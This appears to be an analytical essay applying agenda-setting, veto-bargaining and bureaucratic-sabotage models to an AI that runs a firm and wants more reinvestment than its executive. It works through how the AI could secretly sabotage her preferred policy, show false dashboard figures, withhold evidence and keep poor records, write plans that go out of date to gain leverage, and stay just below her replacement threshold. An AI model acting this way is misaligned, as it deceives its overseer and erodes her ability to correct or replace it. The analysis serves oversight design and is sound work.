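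MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, no message does better than "babbling", a message unrelated to the facts. An executive could therefore believe an AI that wanted 40, as she does, but she would have little need to veto its proposals.

These results assume that the sender can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this assumption as one end of a range. At the other end, which Grossman and Milgrom each analysed in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A real AI may be somewhere in between if its training has made it reluctant to state falsehoods, but it could still choose which true figures to put on the dashboard.

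### What silence means when the AI could prove its case

Suppose the AI cannot forge evidence but can decide whether to show it. If the fallback is 20, the AI can prove this with signed contracts and bank records, and the executive will then accept a proposal of 60. So if the AI shows her nothing, she should conclude that the fallback is 40 and refuse anything higher, which makes her veto effective again.

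This also works with more possibilities. Suppose the fallback could be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, all equally likely, and the AI can prove which one is true.

| Fallbacks that silence could mean | Her average loss | Highest plan she signs after silence | Plan the AI gets by proving the lowest fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
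| 30, 40 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the AI stayed silent in every case, the executive would sign a plan of up to 60. But an AI facing a fallback of 0 can get 80 by proving it, so it does. Silence then rules out a fallback of 0, which lowers the highest plan she will sign to 55. Now an AI facing a fallback of 10 does better by proving it. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the table until silence can only mean a fallback of 40.

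This works only if the executive knows whether the AI wants more or less reinvestment than she does, because that determines which facts it would hide. She must also draw the right conclusion from its silence. If she infers nothing from it, she still thinks 20 and 40 are equally likely and signs 50.

She must also know that the AI would have the proof. Suppose the AI can prove a fallback of 20 only half the time. Its silence could then mean that the fallback is 40 or that the AI has no proof. After silence, there is a one in three chance that the fallback is 20, so her expected loss is 6.7 points and she signs any proposal up to about 46.7. An AI could take advantage of this by keeping poor records.

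The hardest condition for an AI-run firm to meet is that the AI cannot forge the evidence. If the AI keeps the accounts, writes the delivery logs and answers the suppliers' emails, its proof may be no more reliable than its forecast unless someone else can measure the same things. Proof also doesn't improve the fallback. An AI that has let reinvestment fall to 20 can show her accurate figures and get her to approve 60.

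### When bad service looks like a bad policy

So far the executive has been unsure what the firm would do after a refusal. She may instead know that it would carry on at 40 but be unsure whether 40 is a good policy. She would then judge the policy by its results, which the AI produces.

Unlike Hirsch and Kastellec's model, in which everyone can see the sabotage, *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency* (Heo and Wirsching, 2025) studies sabotage that voters cannot see. A politician decides whether to introduce a reform that may or may not work. She and the officials who carry it out know whether it works, but the voter does not. The officials dislike the reform and can secretly undermine it, though doing so has some downside for them. The voter sees only how good public services are, which also depends on luck, and then decides whether to keep the politician, whose opponent would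 repeal the reform.

The voter keeps the politician if services are good enough. Officials sabotage a reform only if it would otherwise work, since a reform that doesn't work will produce bad services anyway. They also have to dislike it enough to make sabotage worthwhile. The voter knows that officials may be sabotaging a reform, but he cannot tell a bad reform from a sabotaged good one, so sabotage can still benefit them.

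Sabotage is most effective when the voter is undecided. In the firm, suppose the executive keeps her policy of 40 only if a service score reaches a certain bar. The score averages 1 if the policy works and the AI runs it properly, and 0 otherwise. It varies around that average following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With the bar at 0.5, a policy that works survives 69 percent of the time if the AI cooperates and 31 percent if it does not. If she is so sceptical of the policy that the bar is 2.5, sabotage lowers its chances only from 7 percent to 1 percent. If she likes it so much that the bar is −1.5, sabotage lowers them only from 99 percent to 93 percent.

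Suspecting sabotage also reduces how much she can learn from a trial. In the earlier example of a trial lasting one quarter, a good quarter raised her confidence in 40 from 50 to 67 percent, and a bad one lowered it to 25 percent. Suppose she thinks that if 40 suits the firm, there is an even chance the AI will secretly make it perform as if it did not. A good quarter then raises her confidence only to 60 percent, and a bad one lowers it only to 40 percent.

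How this affects her decision depends on how much confidence she needs to keep her policy. If she needs 35 percent, she now keeps it even after a bad quarter, because she can blame the AI. If she needs 65 percent, she now drops it even after a good quarter. Heo and Wirsching find the same split among voters. Suspected resistance makes supporters of a reform more forgiving and opponents stricter, although resistance can only make services worse.

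Politicians may respond to this by avoiding an unpopular reform even when it would work. They may also introduce a popular reform that will not work, because they can blame the officials. In that case the officials would be better off if they could commit not to interfere. Similarly, a manager with a weak but popular plan might welcome an AI that her board distrusts.

### Uncollected rubbish and missing arrests

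Heo and Wirsching open with two American cases. In October 2021, New York City ordered its employees to get a Covid-19 vaccine or go without pay from November 1. About a third of sanitation workers had not had a dose. Gothamist's *Complaints uncollected trash quadruple after NYC launches new COVID vaccine mandate* reported 5,249 complaints about missed collections in the week to October 26, up from 1,109 in a week a month earlier. Complaints rose fiftyfold in parts of Staten Island.

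The sanitation department told NY1 that the number of missed collections was "abnormal" and that it was looking into whether workers had slowed down on purpose (*Sanitation looks into missed trash collection on Staten Island, Brooklyn*, 2021). The commissioner conceded that there had been a slowdown and, according to Heo and Wirsching, that trucks were finishing their routes half empty. The head of the union denied there was a slowdown and said crews had been busy clearing drains before a storm, but Gothamist noted that the complaints began days before the rain. On the day the order took effect, Fortune's *New York City vaccine mandate may leave some essential services unmet* (2021) reported rubbish on the pavements and quoted the fire commissioner complaining that some firefighters were also working slowly.

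The missed collections started more than a week before anyone lost pay, which is good evidence of a slowdown rather than a shortage of crews caused by suspensions. The case fits the model less well in another respect, because the mayor and the press linked the uncollected rubbish to the vaccine order almost at once. Residents had less reason to wonder whether the policy itself had failed, so this looks more like open pressure than hidden sabotage.

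Blame can take much longer to establish. After a blizzard in December 2010, the New York City Department of Investigation looked into whether sanitation workers had deliberately cleared snow slowly. Its *DOI Issues Report on Allegations of Possible City Worker Slowdown* (2011) came out the following June, which would be too long a wait for an executive who has to decide on a plan this quarter.

In the second case, Chesa Boudin became San Francisco's chief prosecutor after promising reform, and charged police officers with using excessive force. Voters recalled him on June 7, 2022, by 55 percent to 45. During the campaign, residents complained that officers ignored crimes and told them the prosecutor would not press charges anyway. Boudin later said that body-camera footage showed officers reminding victims to vote in the recall, though he was not a neutral witness.

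The statistical evidence comes from a study by Yogev, Anna Kyriazis, and Lauren Schechter in Yogev's 2024 dissertation, *Criminal Justice Reform*. They compared trends in police activity in the ten weeks before and after the recall vote. Stops that officers started themselves, crime reports by officers, and arrests all fell before the vote and began to rise immediately after it. Emergency calls and online crime reports from the public changed little, so a change in crime is an unlikely explanation. Boudin stayed in office for another month, so the rise began before a new prosecutor could change any policy.

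This shows fairly convincingly that police behaviour changed around the vote, but it is weaker evidence that officers were trying to influence it. The police chief said at the time that the force had serious morale problems. Officers may have seen little point in making arrests under Boudin and regained motivation when he lost. The study also cannot show how many votes the slowdown changed, if any. *Political Power of Bureaucratic Agents* (Wirsching, 2023) makes a similar argument about New York's police, that officers who disagree with politicians can hold back effort to gain leverage through the voters.

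### What carries over to an AI-run firm

The executive has the same problem as the voter. When deliveries are late under her policy, she cannot easily tell whether the cause is a bad policy, poor execution by the AI, or bad luck. If the model applies, she is most exposed when undecided, which is also when she is most likely to want a trial and pay attention to its results.

Sabotage could be easier for an AI than for a city workforce. Thousands of sanitation workers have to act together, and residents can see a truck drive past full bins. One AI that handles purchasing and scheduling doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, and fewer people see what it does. It might not even have to make the service worse. New Yorkers could see the rubbish on their own street, but an executive who sees deliveries only on the AI's dashboard would react to a false figure as if it were true.

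The model also assumes that officials stop resisting after the election, but an AI that keeps running operations could keep resisting. Heo and Wirsching's published analysis includes a version in which resistance can continue after each election. Voters then become stricter towards the reform because they expect officials to keep spoiling it. Similarly, even an executive who was certain that 40 was right for the firm might give it up if she expected the AI to keep running operations badly, because she would count that as a continuing loss.

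## Repeated proposals when the fallback keeps decaying

An executive can face a continuing loss even if nobody sabotages anything, because a plan that fits the firm today will fit less well next year. Suppose she approves a plan to reinvest 40 percent of free cash, with a price list and delivery routes to match. Then a supplier raises its prices, many customers move across town, and the tax rules change. The firm still reinvests 40 percent, as she wishes, but the plan works a little worse each month until somebody updates it.

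In the earlier examples of a badly run firm, the executive voted once, so the AI could use the loss as leverage only once. If the loss recurs, the AI can ask for something each time, and whatever the executive approves becomes the fallback for the next vote. Economists call a fallback that depends on earlier decisions an endogenous status quo.

### Eight approvals

Suppose the ageing plan adds a running loss of 5 points each quarter, and only a newly approved plan removes it. The AI proposes one plan a quarter. The executive considers only the current quarter.

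In the first quarter, refusing would leave the firm at 40 with a running loss of 5, so she accepts anything up to 45, and the AI proposes 45. The new plan fits current prices and suppliers, so the running loss disappears, but 45 is now the fallback. By the second quarter, that plan is out of date too, and keeping it would bring a running loss of 5. Refusing would therefore lose her 10 points, 5 for the distance from her preferred 40 and 5 for the running loss, so she accepts a proposal of 50.

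| Quarter | Last approved policy | Plan she signs | Her loss after signing | Her loss if she had refused every plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 55 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 60 | 65 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 65 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | 75 | 35 | 35 |
| 8 | 75 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 9 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 45 |

After eight approvals the firm is at 80, the AI's ideal point. If the AI asks for slightly less than the maximum each time, every approval leaves her better off that quarter than a refusal would have. From the ninth quarter on, the AI keeps proposing 80, and she approves because the update is worth 5 points to her and no longer moves the policy.

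If *d* is the running loss that each quarter adds, the policy after *t* quarters is

x = min(e + dt, a)

Drift of 5 points a quarter took the firm along the same path without anyone approving it. Here, however, the files contain eight signed plans, and each fixed a real problem. More frequent reviews would not help her. If she voted twice a quarter, each plan would move the firm 2.5 points instead of 5, and the firm would still reach 80 after two years.

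### Why the policy ends at the setter's ideal

*Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) proves a general version of this result. In the model, a policy has a position, on which the two sides disagree, and a quality, which both want as high as possible. Quality falls over time, and a new policy restores it. A permanent setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal in every period.

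Without decay, a firm at 60 stayed there because the two sides could not agree on a change. Decay makes both sides want an update. The executive would sign one that moves the firm to 65, so the AI proposes that instead of one that keeps the firm at 60. She cannot propose a move back, and the AI never wants one, so the next round of decay starts from 65 and the policy can only move towards 80.

The starting point affects only how long this takes. With a fallback of 20, the executive would sign 65 in the first quarter and the firm would reach 80 in the fourth, just as it would from 60. From 100, both sides would agree to 80 at once. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) restates the result in these terms before turning to a setter who can lose the power to propose when a plan fails.

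The arrival of the car is a real example of decay. Early traffic rules did not anticipate cars, and thousands of children died on city streets. Everyone wanted new rules, and many different rules would have reduced the deaths. Cities adopted rules that favoured drivers over pedestrians, which Callander and Martin attribute to the balance of political power at the time. They contrast this with a minimum wage that inflation erodes, where employers gain what workers lose. The two sides cannot agree on a correction, so the policy changes without a vote.

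Decay can be irregular. If the running losses in five successive quarters were 0, 0, 15, 0 and 25, the firm would stay at 40 for two quarters, move to 55, stay there for a quarter, and then move to 80. Callander and Martin prove that random decay changes the timing of the moves but not where they end.

In the basic model, the new policy takes effect before the decay harms anyone. An auditor reviewing the firm's quarterly results would see good service throughout and an executive who kept giving way for no visible reason. Callander and Martin call this smooth path extreme and do not offer it as a description of real politics. If each proposal takes the setter some effort, for example, the setter waits, lets decay build up, and then asks for a larger move. Drafting a plan takes an AI very little effort, so its proposals might be small and frequent, which would make the total movement easy to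 miss.

### What a far-sighted executive would do differently

In the eight-quarter example, looking ahead does not help the executive. Whether she signs or refuses in the first quarter, she loses 5 points that quarter and faces a loss of 10 in the next. The 5 points come from the distance from her ideal if she signs, or from the effects of an old plan if she refuses. The last column of the table shows that she loses just as much by refusing every plan as by signing until the ninth quarter, and more after that. Callander and Martin prove that a far-sighted voter accepts the same path as a short-sighted one whenever the losses from decay simply add up like this.

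She might threaten to refuse everything until the AI makes a better offer, since refusals keep the firm far from 80. But once the accumulated loss passes 40 points, she would rather have 80 than keep refusing. The AI knows she will give in then, so it has no reason to offer her more in any earlier quarter.

Looking ahead does matter if decay gets more or less harmful as it builds up. Suppose one missed update causes a loss of 5 points but two cause a loss of 15. If the executive signs 45 now, she will face a loss of 10 next quarter, and if she refuses, she will face 15. A far-sighted executive would therefore sign a proposal above 45, and the firm would move faster. If two missed updates caused a loss of only 7 points, she would face a smaller loss next quarter by refusing than by signing 45, so the AI would have to ask for less.

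A far-sighted executive would also refuse some plans that a short-sighted one would welcome. Suppose a plan for 60 comes with a new stock system worth 21 points to her at first and 5 points less each quarter after that. Compared with a well-run firm at 40, signing would leave her 1 point better off this quarter, and refusing would leave her 5 points worse off. But once she has signed, the system ages and the AI resumes its requests, until the firm reaches 80. If she expects the same offer next quarter, she loses 6 points now by waiting but postpones that whole decline, which gains her 5 points in each of the following eight quarters and 1 point in the ninth. Callander and Martin describe this kind of refusal, which delays an improvement that both sides want, as avoiding a slippery slope.

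A binding long-term agreement could be better for both the executive and the AI. Suppose losses grow with the square of the distance from a party's ideal, and each quarter of ageing adds 200 points to the executive's loss. The firm then moves to 54, 60, 64, 68, 72, 75, 77 and finally 80. The early moves are large because the first steps away from her ideal hurt her least. Over those eight quarters, a fixed rate of 69 would leave both sides with smaller total losses than this path, because it spares each of them the quarters when the policy is furthest from their ideal. But the executive would have to move to 69 at once and trust the AI not to ask for more when the plan aged. She refuses because the AI would ask for more. Callander and Martin trace the problem to institutions that can make only short-term deals, such as a legislature that cannot bind later sessions.

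They also consider who notices decay first. In their main example, Congress proposes and the President can refuse. The President learns of problems earlier because government agencies report to him, so Congress sometimes asks for too much and he refuses. He accepts quickly only when a large problem appears, so decay builds up, especially if it arrives slowly. He does better than he would if both sides had the same information, though the policy still ends at Congress's ideal.

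In an AI-run firm, the AI would probably notice the decay before the executive did. In the model, a setter with this advantage makes the same request however much the policy has decayed, and the voter always accepts. If the voter took larger requests as evidence of worse decay, the setter would always make large requests. If the running loss in any quarter were equally likely to be 0 or 10 points, the AI would ask for 5 points every quarter, and the executive would concede them even when the plan still fitted perfectly.

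### A board that votes by majority

A setter who can keep making proposals to a board that decides by majority may not need the fallback to decay. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a fixed number of votes, each between a new proposal and the current default (the paper's term for the fallback). The winner becomes the default for the next vote, and only the winner of the last vote takes effect. The setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result and cannot commit to later proposals. Voters correctly anticipate what will follow from each vote.

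The result depends on a condition called manipulability. A set of options is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. When the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, Ali and colleagues prove that the setter gets its favourite from every starting point, given enough rounds of voting, if and only if the options are manipulable. If they are, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

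Suppose a firm has three directors, Carla, David and Emma, and can build a warehouse, buy a rival, open shops or change nothing. (The rankings come from an example by Ali and colleagues; the business options are an illustration.)

| | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Warehouse | Rival | Shops | No change |
| Carla | No change | Warehouse | Rival | Shops |
| David | Rival | Shops | No change | Warehouse |
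| Emma | Shops | No change | Warehouse | Rival |

All three directors prefer no change to the warehouse. But David and Emma prefer shops to no change, Carla and David prefer the rival to shops, and Carla and Emma prefer the warehouse to the rival. The AI likes each of these moves, so the options are manipulable.

With three votes and a default of no change, the AI proposes shops, then the rival, then the warehouse. Directors who looked only one vote ahead would pass all three. Far-sighted directors also pass them, as working backward from the last vote shows. In that vote, the AI will win with shops if the default is still no change, with the rival if the default is shops, and with the warehouse if the default is the rival.

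In the second vote, if the default is no change, passing shops ends in the rival and refusing ends in shops. Carla and David prefer the rival, so they pass shops. If the default is already shops, passing the rival ends in the warehouse and refusing ends in the rival. Carla and Emma prefer the warehouse, so they pass the rival.

At the first vote, the directors know that passing shops will lead to the warehouse and rejecting it will lead to the rival. Carla and Emma again prefer the warehouse and vote yes. They support the AI in all three votes, although both would rather have kept things as they were. Emma cannot keep things as they were by voting against shops, because Carla and David would then take the firm to the rival, which she likes least.

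The problem is not manipulable if the board decides only the reinvestment rate and the middle director's ideal rate is 40. Directors whose ideal is 40 or lower form a majority and would reject any increase above 40, so a firm that starts at 40 stays there. Ali and colleagues show that adding transfers of money makes any such problem manipulable. An AI that put the reinvestment rate and every department's budget into one plan would therefore have a much stronger position than one that had to propose them separately.

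Repeated proposals can work even when only budgets are at stake. Suppose the three directors' departments have $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000, and the AI wants all of it for expansion. At each of three votes, it proposes to take the largest remaining budget. The first two directors foresee that they will end with nothing whatever they do, so they are indifferent and lose nothing by voting yes. This version depends on how indifferent directors vote. If they support the AI only in the last two votes, the smallest department keeps its $20,000.

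The setter also needs a last vote that everyone can foresee. Diermeier and Fong (2010) study a setter who can always reopen a decision in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*. Ten units of money start out as 3 for the setter, 3 for one voter and 4 for another. In a single vote, the setter could propose 7, 3 and 0, and the first voter would accept because she loses nothing. If the setter can propose again, she refuses, because the second voter would have nothing left to lose and no reason to oppose a later proposal to take the first voter's 3 units. The voters therefore protect each other, and the setter ends with only 4 units. This suggests that a board that can reopen its decisions indefinitely may be safer than one with a fixed deadline for the annual budget. Ali and colleagues point out that a setter could gain by inventing a deadline.

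They leave open how far voters could protect themselves by forming blocs. In the warehouse example, the three directors could protect themselves with a binding agreement to reject every proposal, and each would prefer the result to the warehouse.

### Why a sole executive can hold out

If any of the three directors ran the firm alone, the AI could not get its warehouse. Carla would refuse every proposal and keep things as they are. David would accept buying the rival and refuse everything after it. Emma would accept only the shops. Each would get their favorite option, but together they get the warehouse, which all three rank below doing nothing.

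A person who decides alone can refuse every time and keep the first default, so she never has to accept a final result she likes less, but no director has that power under majority rule. The theorems extend to other voting rules only if no single voter can block a proposal. With *n* directors and *k* votes needed to pass a plan, the number of rounds that guarantees the setter its favourite division of a budget is *n*/(*n* − *k*), rounded up. On a board of nine that needs seven votes, the setter would get that division within five rounds. If the board needs all nine votes, the formula divides by zero and the guarantee disappears, because every director has a veto.

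Repeated proposals may still reduce how much a sole executive gains from keeping her limits private. According to *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2023), under some conditions a proposer who can keep making offers does as well as one who can commit to its offers in advance. The proposer first reaches agreement with the kinds of veto player who have little to gain, and can then credibly demand more from those who refused. Even so, the executive can always fall back on the first default.

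That protection requires a default that doesn't get worse. In the board example, leaving things unchanged is worth as much to Carla after three refusals as it was at the start. But in the eight-quarter example, every refusal leaves the executive with an older plan, so she cannot keep the fallback she began with. A board that votes by majority lacks the protection even when the default doesn't decay.

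### An operator that can influence the decay

These theorems concern legislatures, so applying them to an AI-run firm is an inference. In Callander and Martin's model, decay comes from outside, through new technology or a changing population, and the setter cannot affect its speed. An AI that runs operations might be able to. If it raised the running loss from 5 points a quarter to 10, the firm would get from 40 to 80 in four quarters instead of eight.

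Faster decay might not hurt the AI the way the leaking warehouse roof does, because the executive signs before the loss occurs. But she must have good reason to expect the loss. If the AI could update the old plan without her approval, and also wanted the firm to run well, it would update the plan after a refusal, so she could refuse and keep 40.

The AI's leverage therefore depends heavily on which repairs need her signature. Callander and Martin note that some policies can correct themselves, as American pensions do when they rise with inflation, and that officials could repair others without a new law. Either would deprive the setter of leverage, so they argue that a setter gains from agencies that cannot adapt. An AI that writes the plans and runs operations could create this rigidity through how it words a plan. For example, it could name one supplier at one price, so that a price change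 requires new approval, instead of committing to the cheapest reliable supplier, which would let it adjust without her.

There seems to be no evidence that any AI has deliberately written plans that would go out of date, and a rigid plan could just as easily come from a cautious lawyer. Stronger evidence would be an AI that freely adjusted prices and suppliers when this helped expansion, but held similar changes back for the next plan when they would have made 40 work better.

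The setter in the model also keeps its position forever. An AI that expected to lose its role might make concessions early, as in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, and ask for less than 5 points a quarter.

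## What changes when the executive can amend the plan or replace the AI

Romer and Rosenthal modeled voters who could only accept or reject a school budget. An executive can also amend the AI's plan, for example by crossing out 60 and writing 40. She can send the plan back and ask for a better one, or write her own with her finance director. If the AI keeps pressing for expansion, she can take operations away from it. Unlike a school board, which has a legal monopoly on putting budgets to a vote, an AI has no legal monopoly on a firm's plans.

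If the executive could amend the plan or replace the AI without losing anything, the firm would end up at 40 whatever the fallback, and the AI's control of proposals and operations would give it no leverage. This is a serious objection to applying the setter model to firms. She does have these rights, but how much they help her depends on how well she can use them without the AI.

### Who can only accept or refuse

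Closed rules, which bar amendments, are common even among people with plenty of formal power. The Rules Committee of the US House of Representatives, which the speaker controls, decides whether members may amend a bill on the floor. In 2025 it barred all amendments on about 84 percent of the measures it sent to the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members Power to Change Bills*. Company law has closed rules too. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders vote on a merger agreement's "adoption or rejection".

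Boards of directors can usually amend what managers bring them, which makes them a better comparison for an executive. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, studied the minutes of board meetings. The boards saw a single option on 99 percent of the issues they discussed, and disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3 percent. They asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on 8.1 percent.

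In 63 percent of meetings, the directors did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive, so they were not passive. The low rate of disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a manager may drop a plan that the directors are likely to oppose. But the minutes show that people with the right to ask for alternatives usually decide on the one plan in front of them.

### Writing 40 into the plan

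Under an open rule, the executive amends any AI proposal to 40. With a fallback of 0, this lowers the outcome from 80 to 40. She also needs the right to raise the subject herself, since the AI may prefer to submit nothing.

The AI's plan for 60 includes suppliers, staffing and delivery dates that fit together. If the executive cuts the total to 40, someone has to decide which orders to drop and which contracts to renegotiate. Suppose her amended plan would work less well than one the AI had prepared for 40, losing her 15 points. She would then sign a well-prepared plan for 55 rather than amend it, so the AI can propose 55 if refusing would be at least as bad for her. Her right to amend still protects her from 80, and the better she can draft, the closer to 40 she gets.

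*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent each look into a set of possible projects and may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the principal learns, she picks her favourite and overrules the agent. If she does not, she approves what the agent recommends, because some of the alternatives would do serious harm and she cannot tell which. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

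The model also explains how much the executive investigates. Suppose the best plan is worth 100 to her, the AI's favourite is worth 80, and the AI always knows which plan is which. If she studies enough to have a 25 percent chance of finding the best plan herself, and otherwise accepts the AI's favourite, she gets 85 on average, before counting her time. Raising that chance by another 10 percentage points would add only 2. If the AI's favourite were worth only 30 to her, the same extra study would add 7. She therefore has the least reason to check an AI whose favourite plans are nearly as good for her as the best ones, and that AI decides most of what the firm does.

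Time pressure has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the finished document if they wait for it before getting involved. A principal who oversees too many activities also ends up endorsing plans that are not the best for her. An executive who hands operations to an AI because she is overloaded may be in this position from the start.

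An uninformed principal who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her can protect herself by refusing to approve anything until the AI proves that its proposal is not that project. As with proof of the fallback, this fails if the AI can forge the evidence.

The right to overrule can also make the agent less open. In the model, the agent may start with information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. He withholds it if she is likely to use what she finds to choose a project he dislikes. When their aims differ widely, he tells her more if she cannot overrule him. By analogy, an AI that expects the executive to amend its plans has a reason to leave out the details she would need to write a good plan for 40, such as which orders she could cancel without a penalty.

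Aghion and Tirole also assume that the project goes ahead as the principal chose it, but an AI that still placed the orders could let the firm drift back towards 60.

### Sending the plan back

Asking for another plan seems to be the mildest of the executive's powers. A school district needs weeks to hold a second vote, but an AI can redraft a plan in minutes, so even a badly run firm would do little extra harm while she waits.

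If the AI knows exactly what the executive will accept, however, sending the plan back achieves nothing. Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, modelled a single proposer who can make any number of offers. The outcome is the same as in Romer and Rosenthal's one-offer model, regardless of the number of rounds or how impatient the two sides are. If the fallback is 20, an executive who refuses 60 still faces a fallback of 20, and the AI can propose 60 again.

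A refusal is more useful if the AI is unsure what the executive wants. Suppose the fallback is 20, and the AI thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her ideal is 55 and a 30 percent chance that it is 40. She would sign anything up to 60 if her ideal is 40, and she would sign 80 if it is 55. If the AI could make only one offer, it would propose 80. It would have a 70 percent chance of getting 80 and a 30 percent chance of being left with 20, for an average of 62, which is slightly better than the 60 it could get for certain by proposing 60.

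If the AI can make another offer after a refusal, an executive whose ideal is 55 can foresee that it will offer 60 once 80 fails, so she refuses 80 and waits. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* finds that if both sides lose almost nothing by waiting, a setter that only lowers its offers does no better, on average, than by offering the policy both kinds of executive would accept. Here that policy is 60. The AI would do better if it could make one offer and stick to it.

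The same paper finds a way around this, which it calls leapfrogging. The AI first proposes 30, far below what it wants. An executive with an ideal of 40 accepts, because 30 is closer to her ideal than the fallback of 20. An executive with an ideal of 55 loses nothing by refusing and getting 80 later, because 30 and 80 are equally far from 55. The AI concludes from a refusal that her ideal is 55, and then insists on 80. Its average result is 65, more than it could get from a single offer.

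*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* shows that a new offer may not be a concession. An executive who wants 40 and refuses the plan for 30, hoping for a better one, would get a plan for 80 next. When her ideal point could be any of many values, both falling offers and leapfrogging like this can be stable, and which occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

Making successively lower offers can also help the setter if the executives it might be facing want very different things. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* works this out for a single voter. With a fallback of 30, an executive whose ideal is 40 will accept anything up to 50, and one whose ideal is 55 will accept anything up to 80. The AI proposes 60 and then, if she refuses, 50. The executive whose ideal is 40 refuses 60 and signs 50. The one whose ideal is 55 signs 60, since 50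 would be no closer to her ideal.

| Chance that her ideal is 55 | AI's average result with one offer | AI's average result with a second offer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 53 |
| 80% | 70 | 58 |

The second offer helps the AI when the executive is probably the type who wants less, and hurts it when the executive is probably the type who wants more. In this example, the executive never does worse with two offers than with one.

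New York's school budgets give some idea of what happens in practice, because a district that loses its first vote may hold a second. Evdokimov (2022) set out an earlier version of the same theory in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, and predicted that the second vote would make average budgets higher than in New Jersey, where a contingency plan takes effect after one defeat. Evdokimov did not test the prediction, but reported that between 2015 and 2019 voters rejected at most 2.4 percent of first proposals in any year, and between 17 and 33 percent of second ones.

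*21 of 24 school budgets pass on revote* (Heiser, 2025) reports that, after losing the first vote, eleven of the 24 districts cut their proposed tax increase to fit within the state's cap, and all eleven budgets passed. Two districts put the same budget to voters again. Germantown, which had lost by seven votes, won with 60.4 percent, while Oakfield-Alabama lost a second time. *New Yorkers back public schools in state's budget revotes* (Belmont, 2026) reports 29 second votes, of which five failed.

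By refusing, many voters clearly got a smaller budget than officials had first proposed. How much the smaller amounts affected the second vote is harder to judge, because a budget above the cap needs 60 percent of the vote, so the eleven districts that moved below the cap also needed a smaller share of the vote to pass their budgets. The contingency budget is a mild fallback, though it bars any rise in the tax levy, and officials cannot make it harsher between the two votes. An AI that runs operations could make the executive's fallback worse before it sends her the next plan.

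### What it would take to replace the AI

Unlike the other powers, dismissal removes the AI from operations as well as planning. If the executive replaces the AI, someone else will run the firm at 40, so the old fallback no longer matters to her.

She will lose something by doing it. A new operator has to learn the business, some deliveries will go wrong in the meantime, and records may be hard to transfer. Write *c* for this replacement cost, measured in the same points as distance from her ideal. She now has two alternatives to signing. She can refuse and live with the fallback, which loses her |q − e| + d, where *d* is again the running loss, or she can replace the AI and lose *c*. She compares the plan with whichever is less bad, so she accepts a proposal *x* only if

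|x − e| ≤ min(|q − e| + d, c)

The AI proposes the highest policy that passes this test, unless its own ideal is lower, so the outcome is

x* = e + min(|q − e| + d, c, a − e)

With the executive at 40 and the AI at 80, the formula gives these outcomes:

| Points she would lose under the fallback | Outcome if c = 10 | Outcome if c = 20 | Outcome if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
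| 20 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

If the replacement cost is 10, the outcome cannot pass 50, however bad the fallback becomes. Even if the AI let every delivery run late, the executive would replace it rather than sign 51. If the replacement cost is 40, the AI can get its ideal of 80. The replacement cost therefore limits the AI's power, and how much power it has within that limit at any moment depends on the fallback.

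The ceiling also applies to drift, which a veto cannot stop. If operations had crept up to 60 and the executive's cost of replacing the AI were 10, she would lose 20 by leaving operations there and 10 by replacing the AI. An AI that accounted for this would stop at 50, or propose returning to 50. In the example of eight approvals, a replacement cost of 20 would stop the firm at 60, after the fourth approval.

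The executive's power to replace the AI can constrain it without ever being used. An AI that correctly judges the ceiling stays just below it, so she never replaces it, and an outsider might think the power was only symbolic. She still does not get her ideal of 40. If replacing the AI would set her back 10 points, she ends up 10 points from that ideal, the same loss she would have taken by replacing it.

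The AI's power over the plan depends heavily on how far ahead the executive looks. Suppose changing operators would lose her 80 points in the first quarter and nothing afterwards. If she cares only about this quarter, she counts the full 80, and the AI can get its preferred plan. If she compares eight quarters under the AI's plan with eight under a new operator, the loss averages 10 points a quarter, and the AI cannot get a plan beyond 50. Looking ahead helps her a great deal when she can replace the AI, though it did not help when she could only sign or refuse. An executive whose job depends on the next quarterly results may find it hard to take the longer view.

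The AI could misjudge the executive's cost of replacing it. If it thinks that cost is either 10 or 40, it can propose 50, which she will sign in both cases, or 80, which she will sign only if the cost is 40. If the cost is 10, she will respond to a proposal of 80 by replacing the AI, which leaves the firm at 40. An AI that cares only about how much the firm reinvests, and not about keeping its role, therefore does better on average by proposing 80 if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the cost is 40. Some AIs would then be replaced even though both sides would have been better off with a plan for 45.

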